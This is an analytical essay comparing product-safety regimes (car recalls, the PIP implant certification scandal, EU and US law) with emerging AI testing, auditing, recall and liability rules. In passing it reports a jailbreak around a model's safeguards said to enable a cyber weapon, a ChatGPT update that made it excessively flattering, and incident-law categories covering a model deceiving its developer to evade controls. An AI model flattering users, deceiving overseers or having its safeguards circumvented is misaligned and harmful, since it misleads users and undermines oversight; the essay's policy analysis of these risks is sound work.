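These aims conflict less over some subjects than others. The United States, China and Singapore could all accept the same formula for reporting uncertainty, but they are unlikely to agree on how a chatbot should answer a question about Taiwan.

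### Who should take part

Three possible groups are the subject of *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper that rates each by how quickly it could respond to change, how widely countries would accept its standards and how much expertise it would have:

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
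| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced AI |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, as in ISO's AI committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The Seoul Declaration is a 2024 statement on AI safety by ten countries and the EU. The signatories' institutes know how to test models, but the record of the network, which has nearly the same members, casts doubt on the signatories' high rating for speed. The network took about 20 months to agree on its first guidance, which avoids the most contested kinds of test. That is faster than the three years ISO usually takes to produce a standard, but the guidance is much less than a standard. The United States did not take part in the network's third exercise, so full participation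 is not assured even among allies. If the signatories set safety thresholds, Chinese developers would have to meet limits that China had no part in choosing, or stay out of the signatories' markets.

The United States and China would need to share very little to agree on incident plans. They could settle whom to call when an AI system attacks computers in another country, which records to keep and how soon to reply. They could do this without revealing any weapons tests, but they would not learn whether each other's models were safe.

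A group open to all countries would have the best claim to write standards for everyone, but interpretability is an odd example for the paper to use. The paper notes that NIST thinks interpretability needs more basic research, and a committee of all countries can't supply a method that scientists don't have. The group's low rating for expertise is also debatable, because it would include the experts from the other two groups. Its members would also know the languages and laws that the tests have to work with. The network, by contrast, has no Indian member, and Canada's institute reviewed the Telugu replies in the second exercise.

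Governments shouldn't choose just one group, and the paper doesn't require them to. ISO's committee is the best place to work on what every laboratory needs and nobody has to keep secret, above all a common form of test report. The report would give the exact version of the model, the instructions, settings, number of attempts, margin of error and, where possible, the full replies.

Unlike a kettle test, a chatbot test can be graded again in another country from the chatbot's saved replies. If a laboratory in Toronto runs Thailand's prompts and sends back every reply, Thai reviewers can judge them by Thai law and customs. Thailand would have to trust that the laboratory ran the right model with the right settings, but it wouldn't have to accept Canadian ideas about what is safe for a child. Governments could therefore recognise each other's test runs long before they agree on how to judge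 the replies.

To earn that trust, laboratories could start by testing an open model on questions with definite answers, as the network's pilot did. Those that repeatedly got matching results could move on to concrete harms. Fraud is a good candidate because existing benchmarks agree more closely on it than on privacy or hate. Each country could write the questions and mark the answers in its own languages, while any qualified laboratory could run the tests. Tests of agents should wait until testers can tell whether an agent avoided harm because it was safe or because it failed at a basic step, such as opening a file.

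Governments will probably share tests of AI models' weapons knowledge and serious hacking ability only within small groups of allies. These allies could compare methods using harmless substitute questions and send a few cleared experts to observe each other's tests. Countries outside the group would receive at most the overall result, without the models' answers they would need to do their own grading.

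## Who checks compliance and what happens after a failure

A laboratory's report describes the sample it tested. It can't show whether the maker will keep producing the same product, and it doesn't require the maker to repair one that turns out to be dangerous. Evenflo recalled its rotating child seats after NHTSA tested one, and the agency could have ordered a recall if the company had refused.

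### Cars, dressers and kettles

American carmakers certify their own cars, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces safety rules after the cars are sold. A maker that discovers a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days and offer owners a free repair. If the maker disputes the defect, NHTSA can hear its arguments, order a recall and go to court to enforce the order.

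The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which covers most other American household goods, has less freedom. By law it can't write a binding standard if a voluntary industry standard would adequately reduce the danger and most makers are likely to follow it. Furniture makers had a voluntary standard for dressers, which can topple onto a child who climbs the drawers. IKEA could legally sell its Malm dressers even though they didn't meet it. In 2016, after several toddlers had died, the company recalled 29 million dressers and chests in the United States. Congress passed a law on the problem in 2022, and a stronger version of the industry standard became binding the following year. When a company refuses a recall, the CPSC usually has to win an administrative hearing before it can order one. That can take years, so it negotiates most recalls.

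In Europe, national authorities check goods that carry the CE mark, and they can take a dangerous product off sale or order a recall.

| | US cars | US consumer goods | European goods with a CE mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests before sale | The maker | The maker, or an accepted laboratory for children's products | The maker, plus a notified body for some riskier products |
| Who pays for those tests | The maker | The maker | The maker |
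| Who can stop a product before sale | Nobody | Nobody, for most goods | A notified body, where the law requires one |
| Who can order a recall | NHTSA | CPSC, after a hearing | National authorities |

The manufacturer pays for the first round of tests in all three systems, so a European notified body earns its fee from a company it may have to deny a certificate.

### Thirteen inspections of an implant maker

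The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a notified body's certificate to sell its silicone breast implants in Europe, and it hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. PIP had been filling implants with a cheaper, undeclared gel for years. The French medicines agency, which had noticed an unusual number of ruptures, inspected the factory in March 2010 and uncovered the fraud. About 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than 18,000 of them later had them removed.

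In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, says PIP showed the auditors design files, batch records and manufacturing instructions that all described the approved gel, and hid the evidence of the unapproved one. TÜV Rheinland maintains that its job was to verify PIP's procedures and that the rules did not require it to test finished implants.

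The Court of Justice of the European Union largely accepted this description of the job in 2017, in a case that Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had brought against the firm. It held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but must act when it has evidence that a device may break the rules. Henderson Chambers' *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (2017) calls this a "duty to be alert". The court left the question of when a careless certifier must compensate patients to national law.

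French courts then disagreed about whether there had been any such evidence. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that judgment in 2018. In February 2021, judges in Aix ordered the firm to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case involving more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The judges thought the auditors should have noticed that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

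It is easy to calculate how much gel an implant factory needs. Making 100,000 implants of 300 grams each, for example, takes about 30 tonnes. In its judgment of 25 May 2023, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), noted that PIP had bought too little approved gel for its production, and none in 2004. PIP had not hidden these figures, which were in accounts the auditors could access. The court therefore rejected an appeal court's view that TÜV Rheinland had no reason to make surprise visits before September 2006.

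Le Quotidien du Médecin reported the 2023 rulings as final confirmation that the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was responsible. The company emphasised that the court had quashed all or part of three appeal courts' judgments and sent the case to Lyon, and that the criminal courts had found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. The two accounts are compatible, because PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, which failed to look at a number that would have exposed the deception.

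The EU has since tightened the rules. Notified bodies must now visit makers of riskier medical devices without warning at least once every five years, and test samples of their products. *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* (Verbruggen and van Leeuwen) also examines what the Schmitt judgment means for private certification and standard-setting in other fields. AI auditors face the same temptation to check only the written procedures. Suppose the maker of the hiring tool has a written procedure for testing every release for unfairness. An auditor who compares the release history with the computing bills may find 12 releases and only three rounds of tests, a gap that reading the procedure alone would not reveal.

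### The hiring tool under European law

Under the AI Act, the providers of most high-risk systems assess themselves, so no notified body needs to examine the hiring tool. The toolmaker writes the technical documentation, checks its own quality management, signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database. But providers of systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise they need a notified body. AI in a medical device follows the existing procedure for that device, which often involves a notified body.

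If the toolmaker follows a harmonised standard, an authority that doubts the tool has to show what is wrong with it on the points the standard covers. The authority can demand the documentation, order a fix or take the tool off the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A rejected applicant in Belgium can complain to the authority, but she would first have to suspect that the tool treated her unfairly, which is hard when she sees only her own rejection.

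These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the hiring tool, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied. Its official title, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) quotes, dates it to 8 July, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the same day for the signature. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, reports that the European Parliament and ministers formally adopted the text in June. The Parliament's own timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, which therefore looks like a mistake.

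The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the delay gives the EU more time but doesn't fix this. Job applicants have a different reason to object, because the Act generally exempts systems already on sale when the rules start, until their makers change the design significantly. A company that releases its hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore avoid the duties for as long as it makes no significant design changes.

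General-purpose models have had their own EU rules since August 2025, but there is no harmonised standard for them. Their developers can follow the EU's code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers, demand access to a model for testing, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The July regulation also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger part in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

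### Testing by invitation

Government testers in the United States and Britain see unreleased models because the developers let them. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards so that it can measure what the models can do. Any improvements that follow are voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation.

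An executive order in June 2026 kept this approach by setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order explicitly rules out its use to create a compulsory licence.

In September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, *White House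 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before there is a standard for them to check, and there is no deadline for them to finish. Each company will also choose its own standard, whereas TÜV Rheinland had a European directive to apply.

Existing consumer law has more force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC doesn't need a technical standard to act, because it can hold a company to its own promises. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete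 face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The agency has less to enforce, however, when a developer promises little.

### Three bills and the price of strictness

Three proposals in Congress would replace some of this goodwill with law. None has passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

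| Proposal | Who would test | Main condition on a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

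The MONITOR Act resembles European type approval. The SAFE AI Act goes further than product law usually does because it also covers models a company uses only internally, which was Korzekwa's main worry about testing finished products. It would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

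In each case, somebody would still have to decide which results are too dangerous. The SAFE AI Act gives that job to the government, which would have to set limits that no standards body has managed to set. The verification organisations in the other two bills would raise the same question as PIP about who chooses and pays them.

Stricter testing before release also has drawbacks, according to Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*. The company's Office of Responsible AI asked outside experts to study testing in eight fields: aviation, cybersecurity, finance, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. They found that every testing regime trades safety against other goals, such as efficiency and innovation. Strict testing before sale, as in aviation and medicine, gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow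 to adapt, and regulators often introduced it after well-documented disasters. Early choices about testing are hard to undo. For genome editing and nanoscience, which, like AI, have many uses, the experts favoured flexible rules for each use.

Microsoft sells AI and would save money under flexible rules, so its lessons for AI call for more caution than the case studies behind them. Its central finding is sound and consistent with NHTSA's child seat rules, but it draws too sharp a line between strict and adaptive fields. It puts bank stress tests among the systems that mainly produce information about risk, yet since 2020 a large American bank's result has helped determine how much capital it must hold. Some safety checks also add little burden. Comparing PIP's gel purchases with its output, for example, would have taken an afternoon and caused no delay.

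### A recall on a Friday evening

If a regulator can withdraw a dangerous product quickly, it can be more lenient before sale. Cars are hard to withdraw quickly. Software fixes can be faster, as in Waymo's recalls, but for physical repairs the maker has to find the owners, produce the parts and persuade people to visit a garage. In the United States, about a quarter of recalled cars never get the repair.

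A developer can do almost exactly that with a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. It restored worldwide access to Fable 5 about two and a half weeks later, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

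The episode shows that a recall can work well technically but badly legally. The government used export-control law, which, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), had never before restricted access to an AI model. In its letter, the government cited no standard that the models had failed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon possible, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the trick exposed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and could also be found by other public models. It added that thousands of hours of testing, including work by the American and British governments, had not produced a method that broke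 the safeguards broadly.

NHTSA and a child seat's maker could have settled such a dispute by measuring how far the headrest slipped, but there was no agreed scale for judging whether a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, was serious enough to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic said afterwards that it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scoring system for jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them, and that it would let the government test new models before release. Such a scoring system would be a useful early standard, provided that somebody other than the developers decided how high a score must be for a model to be withdrawn.

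A sudden withdrawal also hurts people who depend on the product. Owners can usually keep driving a recalled car until it is repaired, but a business that had built its customer service on Fable lost access to it that evening. Returning to an earlier version is often less disruptive. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then restored the previous version within days.

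None of this works once a developer has published a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy, and the developer can't alter or delete copies on other people's machines. In 2024 the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but other users' copies stayed online. The European Commission can ask for the recall of a general-purpose model, but if the weights have been published, the developer could do little more than remove the official download and warn known users.

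Checks before release therefore matter more for an open model. A regulator could accept a limited test for a hosted chatbot that its developer monitors and can withdraw, but require a thorough one before the developer publishes the same model's weights. Product law similarly distinguishes between products such as lifts, which a company can take out of service if they are faulty, and pesticides, which it cannot retrieve after farmers have sprayed them. Open models also have safety benefits, since independent researchers can study them and a country can test them without the developer's permission. Requiring a thorough test could delay or reduce those benefits.

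### Counting the injured

A regulator can only withdraw a harmful product if it learns of the harm. NHTSA keeps a census of fatal crashes, and carmakers must send it figures on deaths and injuries that people blame on their vehicles. Since 2021, companies that run automated vehicles have also had to report crashes to NHTSA, which is one reason researchers can compare Waymo with human drivers. The CPSC uses reports from a sample of about 100 hospital emergency departments to estimate how many people each kind of product injures.

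Chatbots and AI agents have nothing comparable. The public AI Incident Database relies mostly on news stories, so it mostly records incidents that journalists notice. California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers to report serious incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A White House task force has also told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

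Laws differ on what counts as an incident. California's focuses on disasters and loss of control, so a toy bear that gives one child dangerous advice would probably not qualify. Most of its categories require actual harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, which would not require actual harm. The draft would therefore cover near misses, which airlines have long studied to prevent accidents. But unlike the state laws, it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Californian officials will publish only anonymous summaries, so outside researchers won't be able to connect an incident with a model's test scores.

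Even complete injury reports would have to be compared with how much each chatbot is used. Suppose chatbot A has 200 million users and 40 reported injuries, and chatbot B has 20 million users and 10 reported injuries. A has four times as many reports, but B has the higher rate, at 0.5 injuries per million users compared with 0.2 for A. Only the developers know how many people use each chatbot, and for what.

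Officials could at least estimate how many incidents they are missing, with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose a state receives 60 reports in a year, a news database lists 40 incidents, and 12 appear in both. If the two lists are independent, the total is about

$$N=\frac{60\times 40}{12}=200$$

The lists contain 88 different incidents between them, so 112 would be missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because dramatic incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

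Any such count would miss some harms. A doctor can see that an airbag broke a child's neck, but when a lonely teenager dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, nobody can be as sure what would have happened without it. The warehouse applicant whom a biased tool rejected may never learn that she was harmed. No hospital will report her case, so regulators need audits of the tool's decisions to find it.

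### What a standard is worth in court

Injured people can also enforce standards by suing. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In 1932 a federal appeals court heard a case about two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. With working radios, the crews would have heard a weather warning, but few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so essential that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission", and found the two tugs' owners liable.

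In a lawsuit, a jury may treat a company's failure to follow a voluntary standard as a sign of carelessness, and may count compliance in the company's favour. Breaking a binding safety regulation is more serious, and in many American states it is negligence in itself. Complying with a regulation usually doesn't end a lawsuit, because regulations set minimum requirements.

The US Supreme Court has made an exception when a federal agency has examined the product closely. In 2008 it held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a medical device that went through the FDA's most demanding review. In 1996 it had allowed a claim over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared only as substantially equivalent to an older one. It would be sensible to require a similarly close review of AI products before shielding their developers from lawsuits. If Congress instead shielded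 developers who follow ISO/IEC 42001, they would get the protection device makers get from the FDA's stricter review after only an audit of their management.

So far, judges have decided AI cases without an agreed standard for what a careful developer does. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. To show that the design was defective, the mother's lawyers would have to argue that a safer one was possible, because they had no set limit to show the app had exceeded, as they would with a child seat that failed the sled test. Either side could use the company's own safety documents as evidence.

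European law will make some of these cases easier. A new product liability directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. If a victim shows that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, the court will presume that the product was defective. Until the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties apply, victims can't use a breach of them to obtain this presumption, though they may be able to rely on other safety laws. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination, so the applicant in Belgium will have to bring her case under equality law.
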